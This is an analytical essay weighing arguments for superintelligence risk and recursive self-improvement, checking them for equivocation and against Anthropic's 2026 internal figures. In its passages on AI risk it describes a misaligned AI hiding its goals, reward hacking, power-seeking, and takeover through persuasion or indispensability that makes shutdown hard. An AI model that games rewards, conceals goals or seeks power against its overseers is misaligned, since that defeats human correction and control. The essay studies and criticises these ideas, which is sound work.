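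*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks people's reasoning about AI risk into chains of claims, contains an example of the shift. A chain that leads from misaligned superintelligence to the elimination of humanity appears 14 times, from 12 speakers. It includes the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. That claim is about possible goals, but the conclusion is about the goals of systems that people actually build. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most printed books are not, because nobody picks the letters at random.

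The argument therefore needs a bridging premise that developers will in effect pick goals at random, or will usually miss the ones they aim for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explicitly uses randomness to define convergence. It calls an instrumental goal convergent if most final goals make it rational to pursue, so that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The random choice represents ignorance about the agent's final goals, but developers have some knowledge of them because they choose the training and can observe some of its results.

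There are also reasons to expect intelligence and acceptable goals to go together in practice. Developers want systems that don't harm them. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features, so that it would be hard for a system to acquire one ability without the other. Dung notes that this is compatible with Bostrom's wording of the orthogonality thesis. But if Railton is right and the learning also shapes a system's goals, a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely, though possible.

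The best reply is that the orthogonality thesis was never meant to show that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals. It removes one reason for complacency, the hope that an intelligent system will also be kind. Separate arguments then have to show that giving an AI good goals is difficult. Thorstad (2026) reviews these arguments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Finally, a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

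Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but objects that they are too mild. A system counts as "misaligned" if it has a goal people would not want it to have, so one that valued green tea slightly too much would qualify. Catastrophe requires a system that gives little weight to humanity losing all its power, or that values something else enough to outweigh this loss. Evidence of misalignment in the mild sense doesn't establish it in the extreme sense, so a defender needs a further argument that the errors grow.

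He also thinks capable systems are less likely to make crude mistakes about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of moral understanding, but Häggström and Dung already expect a superintelligence to understand morality. An answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act.

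### From useful to pursued at any cost

A machine with a strange goal need not be dangerous. A superintelligence that wanted to count grains of sand might do so harmlessly. The usual reason for expecting danger is the instrumental convergence thesis, the thesis that certain means, such as survival, self-improvement and resources, help with almost any final goal. The sand counter would want more computers to count with, and would not want to be turned off. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Gallow, Bostrom relies on this thesis when he describes existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

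Thorstad finds three claims under this one name:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to get from the first claim to the second. Thorstad answers that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, few would commit robbery for money, and fewer still want to rule the world. Each claim therefore needs more support than the one before.

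A defender can reply that a paperclip maker has no such scruples, since it has only one final goal. That is true, but the claim is now about machines with a single unrestrained goal, and the defender has to show that people will build them. Mathematical versions of the thesis have a similar problem. The best-known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, aims to show that in some sense "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. This again counts possible goals instead of likely ones, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't establish the third claim.

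*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) instead bases the step from superintelligence to danger on competition. Systems that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. This argument can work even if most systems are harmless at first, but it needs the premise that nobody will restrain the competition.

Evidence from existing models bears mainly on the second claim. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), leading AI systems have already shown several relevant kinds of convergent behaviour, at least on the most straightforward interpretation. The InstrumentalEval test scores models' responses on six tasks based on the classic list of convergent goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions that a high score doesn't establish that a model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in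 other contexts.

### From intelligence to power

Wanting power is also different from having it. According to the singularity claim, a superintelligence would be out of human control, so it would have to be able to change the world despite human opposition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish this kind of power from intelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A brilliant prisoner may have far less power than a simple program that controls a dam.

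People often move from a difference in intelligence to a difference in power without comment. Another chain of reasoning in *Why They Disagree*, which appears six times, starts with an AI that is far more intelligent than humans. In this chain, the AI can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans can't control it, and the "power imbalance" exposes them to catastrophe.

Whether this is a gap depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is success at achieving goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, a superintelligence is powerful almost by definition. But then the claim that superintelligence is a realistic prospect already assumes that a machine will obtain the means to achieve its goals, and evidence that machines reason well is not enough to support it. If intelligence is cognitive ability, that evidence is relevant, but the argument needs a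 further premise linking cognitive ability to power.

One of several arguments that intelligence leads to power relies on persuasion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a superintelligence would understand people perfectly and know exactly which words would make them do what it wanted, so merely letting it send emails would give it vast power. This assumes that the right words exist for every person and every request, and that an AI could find them with the information it has. People also check with one another before they hand over money or passwords.

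Dependence is another way to connect superintelligence to danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how a superintelligence might become so embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that shutting it down would disrupt society. People would have given it this access themselves, so it would not have to win a struggle for power. This makes the premise easier to believe, but also turns it into a claim about what companies and governments will do, and they could still refuse the access or keep a way to run the grid without the superintelligence.

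A defender may not need superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Dung thinks an AI might overpower humanity even if it surpassed people only in some strategically important areas. An argument built on such abilities can leave out the word "superintelligent" and so avoid the charge of equivocating on it. It would have to name the abilities and show that they are enough to defeat human opposition and that the system would use them that way. Müller and Cannon partly agree. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage without any singularity if people designed or used it badly.

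## Judge whether a charge of equivocation succeeds

Almost every important word in the singularity debate has several senses, so a critic can always find two of them. That isn't enough to show that anyone has equivocated. A charge of equivocation has to pass three tests:

1. Text test: the argument, as its defender wrote it, relies on both senses.
2. Single-sense test: no one sense makes all the premises plausible.
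3. Bridge test: no defensible bridging premise links the two senses.

Using a word in two senses is harmless unless a conclusion depends on the senses being the same. A man who writes that he drew money from the bank and then fished from the bank draws no such conclusion. Under the text test, defenders also don't have to answer for other people's paraphrases. If a newspaper's summary of Chalmers equivocates, that is a flaw in the summary, not in his paper.

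If one sense of a term makes every premise plausible, the defender can use that sense throughout without weakening the argument. Häggström relies on this in his reply to Müller and Cannon, where he holds that "intelligence" can mean instrumental intelligence in both of their premises. By contrast, Thorstad's charge that the Turing example confuses design capacity with intelligence passes all three tests.

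### When a bridging premise changes the dispute

Once a defender adds a bridging premise, the argument is valid again. A critic can still say that the new premise is false or unsupported, but that is now a dispute about evidence.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, raises an objection about meaning before ending with one about evidence. The first is that arguments for a fast takeoff, a leap to superintelligence within weeks or less, "often slide between knowledge acquisition and intelligence improvement". Luuk defines the two separately. If two systems have the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose proposed hypotheses pass their tests more often. A system that gains access to a chemistry library may then propose better hypotheses, but by this definition it has become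 more knowledgeable, not more intelligent.

Luuk's charge of equivocation is incomplete. He quotes Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but none of the quotations uses "intelligence" in both senses. The paper is more useful when it replaces the alleged shift in meaning with a series of conditions. A fast catastrophe follows if a superintelligent system exists, has enough knowledge or acquires it quickly, quickly uses that knowledge to gain control of critical systems, and quickly misuses that control. A defender of the singularity argument who accepts these conditions isn't equivocating, but has to support each one.

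Luuk doubts that a superintelligence could acquire the knowledge quickly, because physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In a simulation, an agent looks for productive hypotheses among useless ones. It picks the best hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a regular agent. With r at 0.05, their chances are 0.905 and 0.145, so the superintelligence picks a productive hypothesis about six times as often. The ratio can't exceed 9, however small r becomes.

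That limit depends on the numbers Luuk chose. When the weaker agent's β is 0.009, the limit rises to 100, and the superintelligence finished up to 55 times as fast in the simulation. The model also fixes the length of each test, so it excludes a superintelligence that designs quicker tests. Luuk doesn't present the model as an empirical one of real AI systems, and accepts that trial and error can be fast when the experiments run on computers. How fast a superintelligence would learn is still an open question, but the answer depends on experiments rather than on what "intelligence" means.

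### Banning the contested word

Some disputes disappear once people separate the senses of a word. Chalmers opens *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, since the squirrel turns as he does. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so no disagreement remains once the two senses are separated.

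It is often hard to say exactly what each person means by a word. Chalmers therefore recommends a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its close synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to state, in other words, some part of what they disagree about.
3. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't verbal too, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

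Banning a disputed word can show whether a disagreement is only about that word. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute once they can't say "planet", but people who argue about whether a man is a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife. This method can mislead when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were our only moral word, banning it would make a real moral disagreement impossible to state. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, and "intelligent" is unlikely to be one of them, because we can describe what a machine does without it.

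The method also works on one person's argument. If the author can replace the banned word with the same phrase in every premise, and the premises stay plausible, the charge of equivocation fails. It can also show that two people only seem to agree. Both may say that machines will soon be more intelligent than humans, when one means that machines will get higher exam scores and the other means that they will be better at running a company.

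### An exchange about machines "more intelligent" than people

A columnist in the Anderson Valley Advertiser, a Californian newspaper, quotes Chalmers asking what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. The columnist answers that Chalmers is apparently unaware that "intelligence is precisely where thinking ceases to be mechanical", and adds that even a convincing imitation of intelligence would still be an imitation.

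If we ban "intelligent", "intelligence" and "thinking", the two might be disagreeing about any of these claims:

- A machine could do better than every person at tasks such as designing AI systems.
- Such a machine would really understand what it was doing.
- People can do some things that no mechanical process could ever do.

Chalmers accepts that the first claim describes a real possibility. The columnist may accept it too, since a machine could be a mere imitation and still produce excellent designs. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no real rain, a simulated engineer can produce real designs.

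The columnist would presumably deny the claim about understanding, but Chalmers's argument doesn't assert it, because he judges intelligence by behaviour alone. If only these two claims matter, the dispute is mostly verbal. The columnist defines "intelligence" so that machines lack it, and that definition implies nothing about what machines will do.

The claim that some human abilities aren't mechanical would be a real disagreement, and evidence bears on it. The columnist cites CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, as proof that people and computers are easy to tell apart. But Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that improvements in image-recognition programs were making these puzzles harder for people and easier for computers. This removes one of the columnist's examples, though it doesn't prove that every human ability is mechanical.

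Either side might still ask which of these things is *really* intelligence. Chalmers argues that answering this kind of question would only tell us how people use a word. That can matter a great deal when the word appears in a law or a contract. For other purposes, he suggests asking what role we want the thing to play and what could play it. In the singularity argument, that role is to produce more capable successors, so he could restate the argument using a capacity he calls G.

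### Bringsjord's computational classes

A critic can also change the meaning of a word while attacking someone else's argument. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, in his commentary on Chalmers, sorts systems by what they can compute. Systems at level M2 can compute whatever an ordinary computer could, given enough time and memory. Systems at level M3 could also solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Bringsjord's main argument, as Chalmers reports it, comes to this:

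1. The AI we start from is at level M2.
2. No M2 system can create an M3 system.
3. AI++ would have to be at level M3.
4. So the AI we start from can never lead to AI++.

Chalmers answers that premise 3 equates intelligence with computational class, a sense far from the one his own argument uses. If people are at level M2, then a mouse, an ape, an ordinary person and Einstein are all in the same class, although they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class, so there may be plenty of room in it for AI++.

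The three tests count against Bringsjord's objection. Bringsjord takes the term "AI++" from Chalmers's argument, which defines it by the gap between a mouse and a person, but uses it to mean a system in a higher computational class. Premise 3 has no support if the term keeps Chalmers's definition throughout, and the conclusion no longer contradicts Chalmers if it means a system in a higher class throughout. Bringsjord could link the two definitions by showing that anything as far beyond us as we are beyond mice must belong to a higher class, but Chalmers finds no argument for that.

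The meaning of "create" also shifts. Computability theory limits what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs, but a machine with physical tools could do more. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an M2 system might still give instructions for building a device that uses them.

Bringsjord's secondary argument is that humans are at level M3 while AI is stuck at M2, so AI can never match us. It doesn't depend on a shift of meaning, but both premises are disputed. Chalmers rejects the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord has used elsewhere to place humans at M3. He answers the claim about AI as he answered Penrose, by saying that engineers might exploit whatever processes the brain uses.

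Other critics refute a stricter claim than the defender made. McDermott describes a series of ever-smaller gains, but he overlooks Chalmers's stipulation that every gain is at least δ. The trilemma's objection to infinite quantities doesn't apply to anyone who expects a large but finite rise.

### Pigliucci's complaint

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and wrote a scathing account, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He complains that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no reasons for his premises and left it to others to disprove them. Pigliucci thinks that, because Chalmers didn't classify the defeaters, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless proven untrue. He also says that intelligence is hard to explain and even harder to measure.

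None of this is a charge of equivocation. People can use a word in one sense without understanding what it refers to, as they did with "water" before anyone knew its chemistry. An undefined word does make equivocation hard to check, because nobody can be certain which sense each premise uses. The remedy is to ask for a definition and then apply the tests.

The published paper supplies much of what Pigliucci found missing. It defines the three levels, argues for each premise and divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. His point about measurement is harder to answer, because a definition of AI++ that compares gaps in intelligence still needs a scale for measuring those gaps.

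Pigliucci comes closer to a charge of equivocation when he says that Chalmers's talk began with the growth of computing power, which isn't the same as intelligence. If Chalmers used that growth as evidence that intelligence would explode, he needed a premise linking the two. When Pigliucci raised the point, Chalmers denied using the word "extrapolation", though several of Pigliucci's colleagues remembered hearing it. We can't check the talk, but the paper doesn't rely on hardware trends, so the charge fails the text test when made against the paper.

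### Four kinds of complaint

Chalmers numbered his premises so that sceptics would have to say which ones they rejected. He counts about seven wholehearted sceptics among the 26 commentaries and says only three of them dealt with his arguments in detail. He isn't a neutral judge of this, but an objection is hard to answer unless you know what kind it is.

Many objections that sound like charges of equivocation are really about evidence. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, which could be true even if Chalmers uses every word consistently. Bringsjord (2011), in the abstract of a paper written with Alexander Bringsjord, goes through several standards for rational belief, the strictest of which requires proof, and concludes that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests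 on faith. This broader complaint about evidence is strongest against people who are sure that a singularity will happen. Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will arrive if nothing prevents it, and he argues for each step, so a critic has to show where those arguments fail.

Some complaints are about whether the conclusion matters. Hanson called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant. McDermott thought people should worry instead about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett thought they should worry about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replies that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He thinks at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about a singularity if there is even a 1% chance of one within a century. This answers the complaint about priorities, but neither the complaint nor the reply affects the support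 for his premises.

| Complaint | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of meaning | Thorstad: the Turing example is about design capacity, but the thesis is about intelligence | One sense that suits every premise, or a bridging premise with its own support |
| Undefined term | Pigliucci: the talk never said what AI, AI+ and AI++ are | A definition, followed by a check that every premise fits it |
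| Unsupported premise | Aleksander: more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design | Evidence or argument for the premise |
| Irrelevant conclusion | Hanson: superintelligence would arrive eventually anyway | A reason why the conclusion matters, or a stronger conclusion with its own support |

A complaint can move from one row to another during a discussion. For example, if a defender answers Pigliucci by defining "intelligence" as skill at designing AI, the new definition may leave a premise unsupported. Luuk's complaint changes from a shift of meaning to an unsupported premise within a single paper.

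### Eden's review of the public debate

Misunderstandings are more common in the press than in philosophy journals. Amnon Eden wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, to help policymakers separate good arguments from fallacies. He had organised conference sessions on the singularity and co-edited a 2013 volume of essays about it.

Eden finds that defenders have caused some of the confusion. They disagreed about what would cause a singularity, how long it would last and whether it would produce superintelligent machines or superintelligent people. He concludes that "singularity" refers to two scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten our existence. In the other, people merge with technology, become superintelligent and overcome disease and ageing. He says newspapers and magazines mix the two up.

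The tests show how serious such a mix-up would be. Suppose a journalist writes that the singularity will arrive by 2045, that the singularity could wipe out humanity, and that humanity could therefore be gone by 2045. If the date comes from a forecast about enhanced people and the danger from a warning about machines, the article relies on both senses. But Eden reports that forecasts for superintelligent machines have a similar timescale. The journalist could cite those instead and use "singularity" in one sense throughout, though the argument would then be only as good as the forecasts.

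Eden accuses critics of attacking film plots. In *Terminator*, a malevolent machine sends robots to kill people. Most writers on the dangers of superintelligence reject that scenario and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to us. Some critics have even attributed film plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from such plots, and refuting *Terminator* does not refute those authors' arguments.

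Eden uses "the risk of AI" in two senses. One of his conclusions is that the risks of AI arise from indifference and not from malevolence, and there he is discussing how a superintelligence would behave. His next conclusion is that the risk of AI is like that of any powerful technology. There he is discussing human misuse, and he quotes a warning about autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators, who may be malevolent. Because he draws no conclusion from the two claims together, this is ambiguity without equivocation. A reader who combined them could wrongly infer that malice plays no part in the dangers of AI.

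The review is less impartial than it first appears. According to its synopsis, it covers arguments for and against concern about the singularity, but Eden then says he will concentrate on false arguments used to dismiss concerns about AI. He therefore looks harder for mistakes on one side. The think tank's board included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Eden relies on Sandberg to support his account of superintelligence. Eden also reports that nobody in his conference sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but this is weak evidence of agreement because people who think the subject is a waste of time rarely attend.

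Some points also count in Eden's favour. He funded the research himself, and the 2013 volume printed a critic's rebuttal after each essay and gave one of its four parts to critics of the singularity. He also calls an objection from the physicist Eric Chaisson "powerful". Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but denies that this would be a greater break than earlier steps in evolution. The review is a good guide to critics' mistakes, but we can't use it to judge which side makes more of them.

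## A worked check of the argument as AI companies put it in 2026

AI companies now make versions of the singularity argument themselves. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set one out in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. They use internal figures to show how much of its AI development the company has delegated to Claude, then consider what would follow if that share kept growing. They word the argument carefully and acknowledge in footnotes that several of the figures have weaknesses, so a reader can check the argument as they wrote it.

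### The argument in numbered lines

With its conditions kept, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Claude does a large and growing share of the work of developing AI at Anthropic, and this is speeding up that work.
2. Most progress in AI is incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work very well.
3. Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals, but its judgement is improving. "Research taste" might be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.
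4. So if the trends continue, and given enough computing power, AI systems could become able to design and develop their own successors fully autonomously.
5. If they did, the pace of AI progress would depend entirely on the supply of computing power, or on how fast the systems found more efficient methods.

Anthropic calls line 4 recursive self-improvement. It says that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but concludes that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. It also describes two other futures. In one, progress stalls. In the other, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this second future.

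Others soon dropped these conditions when they repeated the argument. The headline of a Fortune article, Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), had Anthropic urging "a global pause". Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause, and expected to use it only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Scientific American described recursive self-improvement as systems building their successors "with little human input", where Anthropic had written "fully autonomously". A company where a few people still chose every research goal could meet Scientific American's description but not Anthropic's.

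### Four words with more than one sense

Four words carry most of the argument, and Anthropic uses each of them in at least two senses.

| Word | Sense | Where Anthropic uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Write software | Staff who use Claude to build exploratory tools |
| Build | Carry out the whole development of a model | The title; agents that "build and train models themselves" |
| Improve | Get better at tasks | Scores on public tests; the quality of Claude's code; its judgement |
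| Improve | Make the next system better | "Self-improvement"; future versions of Claude that Claude improves |
| Research | Carry out an experiment that someone else has specified | The test of speeding up training code; reproducing published results |
| Research | Decide what to try, interpret the results and choose what to do next | Anthropic's own definition; "research taste" |
| Accelerate | Staff get more done | Lines of code per engineer |
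| Accelerate | AI models' abilities rise faster | Task lengths that double every four months instead of every seven |
| Accelerate | Each gain speeds up the next | "Compounding acceleration" |

Most of these shifts are harmless because Anthropic often marks them. For example, it distinguishes engineering from research and, within research, running an experiment from choosing one.

The definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system to develop its successor autonomously, but doesn't require the successor to be any better. A system that autonomously developed a slightly worse model would meet it. Anthropic clearly has better successors in mind, but the claim that they will be better needs its own evidence.

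### What the coding figures measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic measures this with its own software, which attributes each line to Claude or to someone else. The company considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that other programs generated.

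The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If she still writes 100 of them herself, Claude's share is 87.5%. So Claude can write most of the code even if people write as much as they used to. Some staff do write less, and one said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code, but we can't tell from the share alone how common this is.

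Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in its research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

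These figures, with the falling rate at which staff have to correct Claude, make it likely that AI has sped up Anthropic's engineering, but they don't show what this leads to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. It reports that some observers see AI's role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools, and a count of lines of code is compatible with both views.

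### The 52-fold speed-up

For every model it releases, Anthropic runs a test that looks more like research. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

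The program either passes the checks or fails, and a clock measures its speed, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. That makes this the most objective of Anthropic's internal figures, and it supports the claim that Claude is superhuman at this kind of task. But Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

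It is even further from being a 52-fold speed-up in research. If running this kind of code takes a tenth of a research project's time, making the code 52 times as fast would shorten the project by just under 10%.

### Choosing what to research

Lines 3 and 4 need evidence about research in the broader sense, and Anthropic offers several kinds. In one test, it found 129 moments in its researchers' real sessions with Claude where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

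The 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic explains this limitation and uses the test only to compare models with one another. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the result among the best evidence for an acceleration, and reports only that Mythos Preview "beat humans 64% of the time".

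Anthropic also describes a project its agents ran "end to end" to test whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

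Anthropic calls this project "open-ended", and also uses the word for coding tasks with no clear specification, such as finding out why thousands of training jobs keep crashing. On the most open-ended of those tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, again with a Claude model as the judge. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use the word more strictly. A project that matches Anthropic's description counts for them as an automatically verifiable task, because the agents had a fixed score to improve. They call research open-ended when the researcher also has to decide what evidence would answer the question.

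### Agents working on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested this stricter kind of research by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' results.

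Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computer chips, and full web access. The authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

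The agents failed at judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the paper's authors had first tried, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on all its ideas within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the kind could exist, which one author compared to "proof by example". Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

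Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely.

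Anthropic's line 2 suggests a different reply, that AI progress may not need much research of this kind. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most of the work between them is incremental. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could fail such tests and still greatly speed up progress. But line 4 is about systems that develop their successors *fully* autonomously, and a system that can't recognise a dead end would still need someone to point it out.

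### From a share of the work to the pace of progress

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the post, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. People supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI made a similar announcement the same month in *Research acceleration*, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

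Neither company's figure is a rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory's project takes 100 days, and Claude does 26 days' worth of the work instantly. The project now takes 74 days, so the laboratory works about 1.35 times as fast. To double the laboratory's speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the 26% includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an example of such work from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

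Anthropic has also run into a new bottleneck, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Anthropic nonetheless argues that its evidence "implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires research taste. People would mostly set the direction, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If the human share were 5% and Claude did the other 95% instantly, the work would go 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but no later model could make the work go any faster, because people would still need as long as before for their 5%.

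Acceleration could compound for a while before reaching that limit, but then it would have to stop. The evidence is about staff who get more done, while "compounding" means that each gain speeds up the next. A charge of equivocation passes all three tests here, because the sentence relies on both senses, neither sense alone supports the step from the evidence to the conclusion, and Anthropic offers no measurement that links them. Anthropic could answer that better models would also help people set the direction, but it would then be giving up the assumption that Claude never acquires the necessary judgement.

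### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues find that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, so they study "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. This term means that AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They point out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

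In their model, better AI systems add to research effort, more research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better systems. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient training) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because they take both research effort and training efficiency to have tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last factor, which is the slope of a line relating models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to the logarithm of the computing power used to train them. They have almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then have to increase research effort by about 15%.

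To see whether AI is near that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the loop is getting stronger and might sustain it soon.

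This test avoids the problem with Chalmers's δ. Rescaling the index would change the last two factors but not their product, so the verdict doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

This conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which training efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure, and everything else the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would amount to about 19% for each of those points. On the other hand, the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and staff are only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity does.

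Even if the loop sustained itself, it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help optimise AI training, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore improve very quickly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly at messier tasks.

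The loop could also produce a short burst of progress and then stall if AI can improve only some of the processes that training requires and the rest become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

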